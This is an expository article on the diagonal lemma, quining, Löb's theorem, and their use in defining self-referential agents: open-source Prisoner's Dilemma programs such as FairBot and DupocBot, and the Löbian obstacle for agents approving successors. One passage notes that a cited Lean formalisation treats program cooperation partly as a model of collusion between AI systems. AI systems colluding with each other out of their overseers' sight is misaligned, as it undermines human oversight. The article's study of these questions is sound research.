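# The diagonal lemma and quining in research on self-referential agents

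## How can a sentence or a program refer to itself?

The diagonal lemma is a theorem of mathematical logic. It states that for any property expressible in the language of arithmetic, there is an arithmetical sentence provably equivalent to the claim that this same sentence has the property. Quining is the counterpart for programs, a way of writing a program that obtains its own source code and computes with it. In 1931, Kurt Gödel used an instance of the lemma's construction to show that the usual axioms of arithmetic, if consistent, leave some truths unproved. Decades later, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, and contributors to the web forum LessWrong took it up to seek exact definitions of agents that reason about themselves, the successors they build and other agents.

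Such agents seem to face an infinite regress. If two agents each predict the other by simulating it, neither simulation ever finishes. Similarly, a finite sentence can't contain a full quotation of itself, because the quotation would need to contain another quotation, and so on. The diagonal lemma shows how a finite sentence can refer to itself without such a quotation. The construction first requires a way to talk about formulas using only numbers.

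### Formulas as numbers

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard set of first-order axioms for the natural numbers. The axioms fix how 0 and the successor operation behave and give the rules for sums and products. An induction schema adds that whatever holds of 0, and of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, holds of every number. None of this mentions sentences or proofs. Gödel's remedy was a code that assigns a number to each formula φ, its Gödel number ⌜φ⌝. (The same corner brackets serve for the numeral that names this number inside a formula.)

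Almost any sensible way of coding formulas as numbers will do. Russell O'Connor (2019), in *How can basic arithmetic make a self-referential sentence?*, builds a code from a function that packs two numbers into one, ⟨x, y⟩ = (x + y + 1)(x + y)/2 + y, so that ⟨2, 3⟩ is 18 and no other pair gives 18. O'Connor codes the symbol 0 as ⟨0, 0⟩, the symbol 1 as ⟨1, 0⟩, and an equation X = Y as ⟨4, ⟨⌜X⌝, ⌜Y⌝⟩⟩, where ⌜X⌝ is the code of X. The false equation 0 = 1 then has the code ⟨4, ⟨0, 1⟩⟩ = ⟨4, 2⟩ = 23. Oberhoff (2024), in *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?*, prefers to read each formula as a number in base k, where k is the size of the alphabet, so the coding only changes the symbols used to write the formula.

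Once formulas are coded as numbers, operations on formulas are functions on numbers. Substituting a numeral for a variable and checking that a list of formulas is a valid proof are both mechanical operations on text, so they correspond to computable functions. PA represents every computable function. This means that for each such f there is a formula F(x, y) such that, whenever f(n) = m, PA proves that m is the only y for which F(n, y) holds. Oberhoff shows that Robinson arithmetic, a fragment of PA without induction, also represents every computable function, even though it is too weak to prove that x + y = y + x.

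Let Prf(y, x) be the formula for "y codes a proof of the formula with code x". Then □φ abbreviates ∃y Prf(y, ⌜φ⌝), the arithmetical sentence expressing that φ has a proof. The textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* warns that the box is slightly misleading, because □φ contains only the numeral for φ's code, not φ itself.

### The lemma and its proof

The diagonal lemma for PA is the theorem that for every formula φ(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence S such that PA proves S ↔ φ(⌜S⌝).

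The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* notes that in the usual coding schemes, no number n is the code of φ(n), because a formula's code is larger than any number whose numeral appears in it. S therefore cannot contain the numeral for its own code, but it can contain a description of a computation whose result is that code.

1. Let diag be the function that takes the code of a formula A(x) to the code of A(⌜A⌝), the sentence that results from putting the formula's own code in place of x.
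2. Let B(x) be the formula φ(diag(x)).
3. Let S be the sentence B(⌜B⌝).

The sentence S is φ(diag(⌜B⌝)) by the definition of B. The value of diag(⌜B⌝) is the code of the sentence B(⌜B⌝) by the definition of diag, and that sentence is S. Checking this takes a single finite computation, so PA proves diag(⌜B⌝) = ⌜S⌝. Substituting ⌜S⌝ for diag(⌜B⌝) in φ(diag(⌜B⌝)) gives φ(⌜S⌝), so PA proves S ↔ φ(⌜S⌝).

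PA has no symbol for diag, so step 2 is shorthand. Written out, B(x) is ∃y [φ(y) ∧ D(x, y)], where the formula D represents diag. The verification step then becomes a proof in PA that D(⌜B⌝, y) holds exactly when y = ⌜S⌝.

### Quines and the recursion theorem

Here is the same trick in one line of Python:

```
s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)
```

Running the line prints the line. The string s is a template that holds the text of the whole program except s itself, with the marker %r where s belongs. The expression s%s inserts s at the marker, and %r puts it in quotation marks. (In a Python template, a doubled percent sign produces a single one.) Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein (2016), in *Löb's Theorem*, describe a two-line program of this kind and distinguish it from two simpler solutions. One is the empty program, which prints nothing. The other opens and reads its own file, and so relies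 on the interpreter to get the program's text.

The parts correspond to the proof one by one:

| In the program | In the proof |
|---|---|
| the template s, with its hole | the formula B(x) |
| the quoted template that %r inserts | the numeral ⌜B⌝ |
| the substitution s%s | diag(⌜B⌝) |
| print | φ |
| the whole line | S |

If any other function f replaces print in both places where it appears, the program applies f to its own source code. Kleene's recursion theorem generalizes this by stating that for every computable function f(p, x), there is a program e that returns f(e, x) on every input x. A programmer can therefore include the step "let p be my own source code" in an algorithm, and the theorem guarantees that there is a program that carries it out.

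The proof follows the same steps as the one above. For any two-input program q, let d(q) be the program that takes x and runs q on the pair (q, x). Let b be a program that takes (z, x) and computes f(d(z), x), and set e = d(b). On input x, e runs b on (b, x), which returns f(d(b), x) = f(e, x).

Agents need the extra input x because an agent in a game has to respond to whichever opponent it meets. The lemma as stated yields a sentence with no input, but there is also a version with a free variable: for every formula φ(x, y) there is a formula ψ(y) such that PA proves, for all y, ψ(y) ↔ φ(⌜ψ⌝, y). The proof carries y along unchanged. The function diag now takes the code of A(x, y) to the code of A(⌜A⌝, y), B(x, y) is φ(diag(x), y), and ψ(y) is B(⌜B⌝, y). If y is the source code of an opponent, ψ(y) can express "this agent cooperates with y". Definitions of agents such as FairBot, which cooperates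 when it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, need this form.

### Equivalence, truth and the Gödel sentence

The lemma makes S equivalent to φ(⌜S⌝), but the two are different strings of symbols. S contains an instruction to apply diag to ⌜B⌝, while φ(⌜S⌝) contains the result as a numeral. A theorem of PA links the two, and any reasoning that relies on the self-reference has to use that theorem.

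A second limit is that φ has to be a formula of arithmetic, which prevents the liar paradox. Suppose some formula True(x) satisfied True(⌜A⌝) ↔ A for every sentence A. The lemma, applied to ¬True(x), gives a sentence S equivalent to ¬True(⌜S⌝). Since True(⌜S⌝) is equivalent to S, S is equivalent to its own negation. Hence no such formula exists, which is Alfred Tarski's theorem that arithmetic cannot define arithmetical truth. Gross and colleagues give a version for programs, in which a quine-like program represents "if this sentence is true, then X" and uses a function Eval to turn quoted code into what it stands for. To evaluate the sentence, the program must first evaluate the same sentence, so it loops forever.

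Provability is different, because □ is a formula of arithmetic. Applying the lemma to "x has no proof" gives the Gödel sentence G, for which PA ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G (⊢ means "proves"). If PA proved G, it would also prove □G, because the proof can be checked within PA. But it would also derive ¬□G from G, so it would be inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true because it is equivalent to the statement that PA does not prove it. If PA proved ¬G, it would prove that some number codes a proof of G, while also proving of each particular number that it does not. Gödel ruled this out by assuming ω-consistency, which is slightly stronger than consistency.

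The lemma guarantees at least one fixed point, but there may be several that are not equivalent to each other. Smorynski (1981), in *Fifty Years of Self-Reference in Arithmetic*, notes that every sentence with G's defining property is equivalent to the statement that the theory is consistent, so all such sentences are equivalent to each other. J. Barkley Rosser's 1936 variant of G is about which comes first, a proof of the sentence or a proof of its negation. For this variant, according to Smorynski, the standard facts about provability have been proven too weak to decide whether all the fixed points are equivalent.

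In 1931 Gödel needed only one instance of the diagonal lemma. Most accounts credit the general lemma to Rudolf Carnap in 1934. Salehi (2022), in *A Reunion of Gödel, Tarski, Carnap, and Rosser*, treats it together with Gödel's, Tarski's and Rosser's theorems as one family with nearly the same proof. Whether Carnap had the full lemma is disputed. On a mailing list for the foundations of mathematics, the logician Peter Smith objected that Carnap showed the equivalence to be true, but not that the theory proves it. Deutsch (2012), in *The Diagonalization Lemma (historical qn)*, answered that Gödel's completeness theorem closes the gap. That seems too quick, because the completeness theorem guarantees proofs only of what holds in every model of the axioms, and a sentence such as G can be true of the ordinary numbers without being provable. Smorynski, who says his search was not exhaustive, finds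 the first explicit statement of the lemma with provability in a 1939 paper by Rosser, a year after Kleene had proved the recursion theorem in full generality. Richard Montague gave the free-variable form that matches Kleene's theorem in 1962.

### From Santa Claus to Löb's theorem

In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether the opposite of the Gödel sentence, a sentence H with H ↔ □H, is provable. The definition of H doesn't seem to settle the question. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that H is provable, by proving more generally that if PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

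The idea comes from a bad proof that Santa Claus exists. Consider the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists", and suppose that it is true. Then both the conditional and its "if" part hold, so Santa Claus exists. This proves that if the sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists. But that is the sentence itself, so the sentence is true, and Santa Claus exists.

The argument does not work in PA because, by Tarski's theorem, PA has no formula for "true". Replacing "true" with "provable" gives a sentence that PA can express, but one step of the argument then fails, because PA cannot infer the sentence just from its being provable. Löb's hypothesis □φ → φ allows that inference for the particular φ in question.

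The proof uses three facts about the box, the Hilbert–Bernays–Löb conditions:

- (a) If PA proves A, then PA proves □A.
- (b) PA proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- (c) PA proves □A → □□A.

Condition (a) holds because PA can check any given proof, and (b) because joining a proof of A → B to a proof of A gives a proof of B. Condition (c) amounts to carrying out the argument for (a) inside PA, which takes about a dozen tedious pages according to *The Unprovability of Consistency*. That chapter's derivation of the theorem goes as follows. Assume that PA proves □φ → φ. Apply the diagonal lemma to the formula "if x has a proof, then φ" to get a sentence L. PA then proves each of these lines:

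1. L ↔ (□L → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
2. L → (□L → φ), from 1.
3. □(L → (□L → φ)), from 2 by (a).
4. □L → □(□L → φ), from 3 by (b).
5. □L → (□□L → □φ), from 4 by (b).
6. □L → □□L, by (c).
7. □L → □φ, from 5 and 6.
8. □φ → φ, by assumption.
9. □L → φ, from 7 and 8.
10. L, from 1 and 9.
11. □L, from 10 by (a).
12. φ, from 9 and 11.

Lines 2 to 7 apply the Santa Claus argument to provability instead of truth, showing that if L is provable, so is φ. Only line 8 uses the assumption. Lines 10 to 12 complete the proof, because proving the conditional makes its own antecedent true.

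Henkin's question is now easy to answer. PA proves H ↔ □H, which implies □H → H, so PA also proves H. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows too. Let φ be a contradiction, ⊥. Then □⊥ → ⊥ is the claim that PA is consistent, and if PA proved that, it would prove ⊥. More generally, PA proves "if φ is provable, then φ" only when it also proves φ. To approve a successor based on the successor's proofs, an agent needs many more statements of this form. MIRI's researchers named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

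The twelve lines use facts about numbers only through the lemma and the three conditions. In *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Rocq*, Bailitis, Kirst and Forster (2025) looked for a shortcut in the proof assistant Rocq by assuming as an axiom that PA represents every function on the natural numbers. This was enough to prove the diagonal lemma, Gödel's first theorem and Tarski's theorem, but not Löb's theorem. The axiom gave them facts about which sentences PA proves, but Löb's argument also depends on what PA proves about provability, which the three conditions supply. Complete formal proofs in this area are long. The one in Coquand (2026), *Auto formalisation of Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem in Binary Recursive Arithmetic*, was written by the language model Claude and runs to about 50,000 lines.

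### Explanations on Arbital and LessWrong

Many LessWrong readers met the lemma through *Diagonal lemma* (Jaime Sevilla Molina, 2016), a short page written for Arbital, a site of mathematical explanations, and now on the LessWrong wiki. The page states the lemma for any theory that extends a minimal arithmetic, mentions that it generalises to several formulas and variables, and turns the liar sentence into the Gödel sentence. It presents quining as the computational equivalent and describes their common insight as the use of subexpressions that, once expanded, are identical to the whole expression containing them. This describes quines exactly but is a little loose for the lemma, which gives provable equivalence rather than identity. The page has no proof, so a reader learns that S exists without seeing diag or B. It also doesn't state the free-variable version, which an agent with an opponent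 needs.

Writers in this field often skip the construction and often call the diagonal lemma itself "quining". The Alignment Forum post *A proof of inner Löb's theorem* derives the version of Löb's theorem that PA can prove about itself, □(□φ → φ) → □φ. It obtains the sentence L "using quining", and says that the author doesn't understand this step well enough to give more than a vague explanation.

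In *Open technical problem*, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch (2022) asked for a different proof of Löb's theorem, structured like a quine, in which the proof as a whole refers to itself and no sentence like L appears. Critch wanted more people to understand the theorem because it shows how agents can reason about each other without simulating each other. The best popular account Critch knew, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*, was still confusing, and Critch blamed the sentence L. People rarely see a sentence that is only about itself, but they often read documents that refer to themselves ("the aim of this post is...").

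A commenter replied that Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein had already done this in Agda, a programming language that is also a proof checker. Their work grew out of a formalisation, based on a "well-typed quine", that began with Fallenstein's help at a MIRI workshop in June 2015, according to Gross's project page, *lob*. In Agda a proposition is a type and a proof is a program of that type, so Gross and colleagues could take □X to be the type of syntax trees of programs that prove X. One of their proofs takes about a hundred lines and assumes a quine, which they compare to the Python program that reads its own file. Another assumes only a quotation operation, like the one %r performs above, and builds the self-reference from it.

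Critch answered that this was a different project, because their proof still uses the sentence "if this sentence is provable, then X". That is correct, since the quine in their construction is a quine for L. A second commenter doubted that anyone could do without such a sentence, arguing that Löb's theorem is the Y combinator, the standard device for producing recursion in the lambda calculus, with a layer of quotation added. The commenter reasoned that a proof whose first step literally checked every step of that same proof would have to be infinite, so it needs some indirection, which the usual proof already supplies. Critch expected to need much of the same machinery and predicted that the new proof would be harder and less efficient than the old one, but thought it worth having for readers who find a self-referring document easier to accept than a self-referring sentence.

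## How can programs that read each other's code cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma?

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D), without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. Whatever the other player does, a player gets one point more by defecting than by cooperating. So if they play only once, two self-interested players both defect and get 0, although each could have had 2.

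In this version of the game, the players submit programs instead of actions, and each program reads the other's source code before choosing an action. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called a Nash equilibrium of this larger game a program equilibrium. It is a pair of programs such that neither player would gain by submitting a different one. A pair of DefectBots, which ignore their input and defect, is still an equilibrium, but there are now others because a player who switches programs may also change the opponent's action.

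The simplest cooperative program is CliqueBot, which R. Preston McAfee, J. V. Howard and Tennenholtz all described. It quines to obtain its own source code, compares it with its opponent's, and cooperates only if the two are identical. Two copies get 2 each. If one player switches to any other program, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 0, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

One extra space in the code is enough to prevent this cooperation. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, calls CliqueBot a poor citizen because it refuses to cooperate with a program that behaves identically but is formatted differently or written in another language. Two people who wrote their CliqueBots independently would almost certainly get 0 each.

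### FairBot

FairBot, introduced in a 2010 LessWrong post, bases its choice on what the opponent does rather than on the exact text of its code. It cooperates with an opponent exactly when PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. Because this definition refers to FairBot itself, it needs the free-variable form of the diagonal lemma. Let φ(x, y) be the formula "PA proves that the agent with code y cooperates with the agent with code x". The lemma gives a formula FB(y) for which PA proves, for all y, FB(y) ↔ φ(⌜FB⌝, y). As a program, FairBot uses quining to obtain its own source code, then searches for a proof that the opponent cooperates with it.

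No opponent can exploit FairBot, assuming that PA proves only true statements about what programs do. If FairBot cooperates, it has found a proof that the opponent cooperates too.

It is much less clear what two FairBots do when they meet, because each seems to wait for a proof about the other. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen if the proof search were limited. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, about 95% guessed that the search would end without finding a proof and the program would defect.

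In fact the FairBots cooperate. Levine credits the theorem to Bárász, Christiano, Fallenstein, Herreshoff, LaVictoire and Yudkowsky, who developed it at a MIRI workshop in 2013 and published it the next year. Suppose that two people have written FairBots F₁ and F₂ in different ways. Let A be the sentence "F₁ cooperates with F₂" and B the sentence "F₂ cooperates with F₁". PA proves each of these lines:

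1. A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A, by the definition of FairBot.
2. □(A ∧ B) → □A ∧ □B, because a proof of both gives a proof of each.
3. □(A ∧ B) → A ∧ B, from 1 and 2.
4. A ∧ B, from 3 by Löb's theorem.

Since PA proves A and B, both searches succeed and both programs cooperate. The argument requires only that PA can verify line 1, which identifies each program as a FairBot, so there is no need to compare the two source codes.

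Whether the programs cooperate depends on which proof they search for. Critch and colleagues also define a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two copies of this program defect against each other, even though it looks more generous than FairBot. The argument is the same as before, with cooperation and defection swapped.

### PrudentBot and the stronger system

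FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone. FairBot gets 2 in that game but would get 3 by defecting. PrudentBot avoids this loss by adding a test. It cooperates with an opponent Y if PA proves that Y cooperates with PrudentBot and PA+1 proves that Y defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the added test, so PrudentBot defects against it.

PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom ¬□⊥, which expresses that PA is consistent. PrudentBot needs this axiom to cooperate with FairBot. FairBot would cooperate with DefectBot only if PA proved the false statement that DefectBot cooperates, so "FairBot defects against DefectBot" is equivalent to "PA is consistent", which PA cannot prove. A PrudentBot that ran both tests in PA would therefore defect against FairBot, and against its own copy for the same reason. Because PA+1 assumes that PA is consistent, the added test succeeds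 in both cases. Only the condition about mutual cooperation remains, and Löb's theorem gives cooperation as it did for two FairBots.

### Provability logic in place of arithmetic

None of these arguments uses addition or multiplication. The MIRI group therefore moved to provability logic (GL, for Gödel and Löb), which has only sentence letters, the logical connectives and the box, □. Its axioms are the laws of propositional logic, the distribution axiom □(p → q) → (□p → □q), and Löb's theorem, □(□p → p) → □p. Any theorem of GL becomes a theorem of PA when arithmetical sentences replace the letters and □ is read as "provable in PA".

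Write [X(Y)] for "X cooperates with Y". Then FairBot and PrudentBot are short formulas:

- [FairBot(Y)] ↔ □[Y(FairBot)]
- [PrudentBot(Y)] ↔ □[Y(PrudentBot)] ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬[Y(DefectBot)])

A modal agent is any agent defined this way, with every statement about the opponent's actions inside a box. The definition may refer to the opponent's actions against the agent itself and against simpler modal agents, such as DefectBot here. An agent whose definition refers to no simpler agents has rank 0.

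The diagonal lemma guarantees that these self-referring definitions have solutions, but not that they have only one. By the modal fixed point theorem, if every occurrence of p in a formula φ(p) is inside a box, then there is a formula ψ without p such that GL proves ψ ↔ φ(ψ), and any two such fixed points are provably equivalent. The condition about boxes is needed because every sentence solves p ↔ p and none solves p ↔ ¬p. Since the fixed points are unique up to provable equivalence, the outcome between two modal agents depends only on their formulas. CliqueBot isn't a modal agent, because it treats two versions of the same program differently.

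A chain of worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on also gives a simple way to compute the outcome. At each world, □φ is true if φ is true at every lower-numbered world. World 0 has no worlds below it, so every boxed formula is true there, including □⊥. It represents the hypothetical case where PA is inconsistent and proves everything. At world 1, PA is consistent but PA+1 is not. From some world on, the agents' computed actions stop changing, so a finite chain is enough, and these final actions are what the agents actually do.

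| World | □⊥ | FairBot against FairBot | FairBot against DefectBot | PrudentBot against CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | C | C | C |
| 1 | false | C | D | C |
| 2 | false | C | D | D |
| 3 | false | C | D | D |

Two FairBots both cooperate at world 0, because everything is provable there. At world 1, each cooperates because the other cooperates at every lower world, and the same reasoning applies at every higher world.

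For PrudentBot against CooperateBot, the first box is always true, so the result depends on the second, which contains "if PA is consistent, then CooperateBot defects against DefectBot". This conditional is true at world 0, where PA is inconsistent, and false at every later world. The box around it is therefore true at worlds 0 and 1 and false from world 2 on, so PrudentBot defects and gets 3. The fixed point is also unique because each row of the table depends only on the rows above it.

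The MIRI group found PrudentBot only after two of its members wrote a program to compute such outcomes. PrudentBot's reference to DefectBot is necessary, because no agent of rank 0 can cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot. Suppose that X is an agent of rank 0 with the formula φ, and that PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. Then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with X. The formula φ therefore gives the same result for FairBot as for CooperateBot, so X cooperates with both.

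### Why there is no best agent

No program can do best against every opponent, because an opponent may reward or punish any feature of the program's code. Three examples count against there being an optimal agent even among the modal agents.

TrollBot cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. It therefore cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against PrudentBot, whose defection against DefectBot is otherwise sensible. In general, if two modal agents act differently against some modal agent, there is another modal agent that cooperates with one of them and defects against the other.

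JustBot is harder to dismiss as perverse than TrollBot. It cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, and it needs no quine because it contains FairBot's code as fixed text. A program that cooperates only with that exact FairBot can exploit JustBot, so the best reply to JustBot differs from the best reply to FairBot. Yet JustBot and FairBot take the same action against every opponent, and no modal agent can distinguish them.

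WaitFairBot shows that each modal agent checks its opponent's behavior only a finite distance up the chain of worlds. There is one version of WaitFairBot for each number K. It defects at every world up to K, whoever the opponent is. At a later world, it cooperates only if its opponent cooperates with it at world K and at every later world below the current one. If a modal agent defects against DefectBot, its action settles on defection at some world n. For any K larger than n, WaitFairBot acts exactly like DefectBot below world K, so the agent defects at world K and WaitFairBot never cooperates with it.

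### Limits on proof length

FairBot as defined above isn't a practical program, because its search never ends if no proof exists. Critch and colleagues instead study DUPOC(k) ("defect unless proof of cooperation") and CUPOD(k) ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), both of which search only proofs of at most k characters. Later authors call these programs DupocBot(k) and CupodBot(k). The limit can change the outcome. For example, CupodBot(10) cooperates even with DefectBot, because no proof that DefectBot defects fits into ten characters.

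Ordinary Löb's theorem doesn't apply to these programs, because it gives no bound on the length of the proof it promises. Critch (2016) proved a bounded version, which appeared in a journal as Critch (2019), in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb’s Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion*. Write □ₙφ for "φ has a proof of at most n characters", and let p(k) be a statement about the number k. Suppose that the proof system proves, as a single general statement, that for all k above some k₁,

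□_f(k) p(k) → p(k),

where f is an increasing computable function. Then there is a k₂ such that the system also proves the general statement that p(k) holds for all k above k₂. The condition on proof length concerns f. Critch and colleagues require f(k) to exceed some positive multiple of log k for all large k. A requirement of this kind makes sense because a proof about DupocBot(k) has to write down k, which takes about log k digits.

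Let p(k) be the statement "DupocBot(k) cooperates with its copy" and let f(k) = k. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, DupocBot(k) finds it and cooperates. The system can prove this implication for all k at once, so the hypothesis holds. Two DupocBots therefore cooperate once k is large enough. Levine lists how large k must be as an open problem.

Searching for a proof by trying every string of up to k characters takes exponential time. But the theorem holds for any search order, so two programs that try the proof of their own cooperation first would finish in a fraction of a second, as Critch and colleagues point out. The designers must supply that proof in advance. Levine also describes programs that simulate each other but have a small probability of acting without simulating, so the loop eventually ends. *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) replaces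 source code with numerical parameters that players can adjust by gradient ascent.

### Cooperation without a Löb sentence

The proof of Löb's theorem relies on the self-referring sentence L, and Critch and colleagues conjectured that a proof without L is possible. James Payor found a lemma that does without L by assuming more. It states that if PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x. The proof is short:

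1. x → (□x → x), a tautology.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from 1 by conditions (a) and (b) on the box.
3. □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
4. □x → x, from 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), from 4 by (a).
6. x, from 3 and 5.

This proof uses neither the diagonal lemma nor condition (c), which was the tedious one to establish. It isn't a new proof of Löb's theorem, though, because Löb's theorem assumes only line 4, which is weaker than Payor's assumption. The FairBot argument gives only □(A ∧ B) → A ∧ B, so it still needs Löb's theorem.

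Payor's lemma applies to agents with a different rule. Let x be the sentence "both agents cooperate", and let each agent cooperate exactly when PA proves □x → x, which says that if PA proves the agents both cooperate, then they do. PA then proves x ↔ □(□x → x), and by the lemma, PA also proves x.

The agents are still self-referential, because each agent's rule mentions x and x mentions that agent. The programmer therefore still needs a quine or the diagonal lemma to write them. Payor's lemma removes the additional self-referring sentence, L, from the proof, so a reader who accepts that programs can use their own source code doesn't have to accept L as well.

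### What bounded agents do, checked in Lean

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, formalised the bounded theory in Lean, a proof assistant that checks each step mechanically. According to their paper, A. M. Berns had already formalised modal agents in Lean, but without limits on proof length. Duclaux and colleagues study program cooperation partly as a model of collusion between AI systems. They designed the definitions and theorem statements, and agents running on the language model Claude wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines. About 96,000 of those lines prove that the system can verify its own short proofs using proofs of bounded length. Critch and colleagues had assumed a linear bound, while the Lean proof gives a polynomial of degree 16, which is enough for the bounded version of Löb's theorem.

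The formalisation also corrects an error by Critch and colleagues, who defined an agent that defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" and stated that it cooperates with CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues show that for large k it defects against everyone. If there were a proof that the agent defects, the "if" part of the conditional would be provably false, so the agent would find a proof of the conditional and defect. The bounded theorem then implies that the agent does defect.

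Duclaux and colleagues' main result is about DupocBot playing against CupodBot. Without length limits, the chain of worlds shows that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, since they do so from world 1 on. Critch and colleagues had conjectured the same outcome with length limits but could not prove it. Exchanging C and D turns each program into the other, but it does not necessarily turn the proofs one searches for into the proofs the other searches for. Duclaux and colleagues therefore chose a proof system in which the two actions are the numbers 0 and 1, with no axiom that fixes which is which. Exchanging the actions in any proof then gives another proof of the same length, so DupocBot and CupodBot take opposite actions against each other. Since no opponent can exploit DupocBot, it defects and CupodBot cooperates, for every k. This proves the conjecture for a proof system built to be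 symmetric, whereas Critch and colleagues had left the proof system unspecified.

Other outcomes remain open because showing that a search fails can require a long proof. For example, a program called AntiBot searches for a proof of at most k characters that it defects against itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The search must fail, because if it succeeded, AntiBot would cooperate and the proof would be wrong. So AntiBot defects. This means that a failed search doesn't always have a proof of its failure short enough to give a proof of the resulting action within k characters. If it did, AntiBot's search would have found a proof that AntiBot defects.

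The difficulty affects DupocBot whenever its opponent cooperates only because some search has failed. Whether DupocBot finds the proof it needs is related to the open problem of whether the system can prove "there is no contradiction of at most n symbols" in about n symbols. Duclaux and colleagues determine the outcomes of 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs, and the other nine depend on questions of this kind. A bounded PrudentBot has the same problem. Without limits, PA+1 could prove that a search in PA fails, but here both tests have the same limit k, so it is also unknown whether two bounded PrudentBots cooperate.

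### Does cooperation survive in a population?

When FairBot's cooperation results appeared on LessWrong, one commenter objected that a population of FairBots would be unstable. CooperateBots do just as well among FairBots as FairBots do, so they can accumulate through random mutation. Once there are enough CooperateBots, DefectBots can survive by exploiting them. The commenter expected such a population to end in mutual defection, and thought a population of CliqueBots would be safer because it punishes every mutant immediately.

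Duclaux and colleagues analyze the equilibria among eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot, CooperateBot, DefectBot and TitForTatBot, which simulates its opponent against CooperateBot and copies the result. For the few undecided pairings, they assume that the hard proofs don't fit within the limit. The equilibria then fall into three connected groups. In the first, both players always cooperate and each get 2. The second is a single mixed equilibrium, in which mutual cooperation has probability 11/18 and each player expects 3/2. In the third, both players always defect and each get 0. Every fully cooperative equilibrium gives DupocBot a probability of at least 1/9, and no other program appears in all of them.

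They also simulated 1,000 populations with random starting shares, and all of them reached full cooperation. DupocBot survived in every run, and in 955 runs both CooperateBot and TitForTatBot survived beside it. The simulations follow the replicator equation, in which αᵢ is the share of program i in the population:

rate of change of αᵢ = αᵢ × (payoff of program i − average payoff).

The simulations have no mutation term. New copies of a program come only from existing copies, and once all the surviving programs earn 2, their shares stop changing. The simulations therefore leave out the drift that the objection depends on. In a population of DupocBots, CooperateBots and TitForTatBots, a DefectBot gets 3 from each CooperateBot and 0 from everyone else. Drift would become dangerous once CooperateBots made up over two thirds of the population, because a DefectBot would then earn more than 2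 on average.

The figures are evidence against the commenter's prediction that defection would be permanent. Many of the random starting populations contained plenty of exploiters, and cooperation still won. DupocBot loses nothing against DefectBot and gains 2 whenever it meets a copy of itself, so it can spread even among defectors. But when it is rare, its recovery can be extremely slow. When Duclaux and colleagues added two programs that defect specifically against DupocBot or CupodBot, only 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation, and most of the rest were still defecting at the end of the longest runs. In a finite population with mutation, chance could also eliminate DupocBot before it recovers, which can't happen under the replicator equation.

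## What goes wrong when an agent relies on proofs about itself or its successors?

FairBot needs a proof about only one action of one opponent, but an agent that can rewrite its own code or build a successor has to establish something about every action the successor will take. In the 2013 paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff asked when such an agent can approve a successor of its own design. If each generation can approve the next, the design "tiles", repeating over time like tiles across a floor.

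### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent has a goal G. It takes an action b only if its theory T proves b → G, "if the agent does b, then G comes true". Suppose that it considers building a successor that follows the same rule with a theory T′, and write □′φ for "T′ proves φ". The obvious argument for building the successor has three steps:

1. If the successor does b, then □′(b → G), by the successor's code.
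2. □′(b → G) → (b → G), because whatever T′ proves is true.
3. So if the successor does b, then G comes true.

Step 2 is an instance of the soundness schema for T′. The agent wouldn't need this step if it knew which action the successor would take, because it could then look for its own proof that the action leads to G. But a successor is worth building mainly because it will find actions that its builder hasn't thought of. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore require the agent to approve its successor without predicting the successor's actions. They call this requirement the Vingean principle.

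Löb's theorem rules out step 2 when T′ is the same theory as T, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle. If T proves □(b → G) → (b → G), then T proves b → G. This holds for every action b, including those that would make G impossible, so the agent would approve any action.

The diagonal lemma supplies the sentence L used to prove Löb's theorem, the obstacle to self-trust, but it also makes it possible to define a theory that trusts itself. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), note that the lemma yields a theory T that extends ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, with the soundness schema for T itself. A direct definition would be circular, because the new axioms mention the theory they belong to, and the lemma removes the circularity just as it does for FairBot. T is well defined, but it proves its own consistency,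 so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent.

Fallenstein and Soares's own agent follows a less demanding rule. It has a default action and a suggester that proposes alternatives. The agent takes a proposed action only if the suggester supplies a valid proof that the action's expected utility is at least the default's. Anyone who believes the theorems of T can see that this agent does at least as well as its default. The agent can't repeat that argument about a successor of the same design, because the argument uses the soundness schema. With plain ZFC, it can't justify even a rewrite that leaves its code unchanged.

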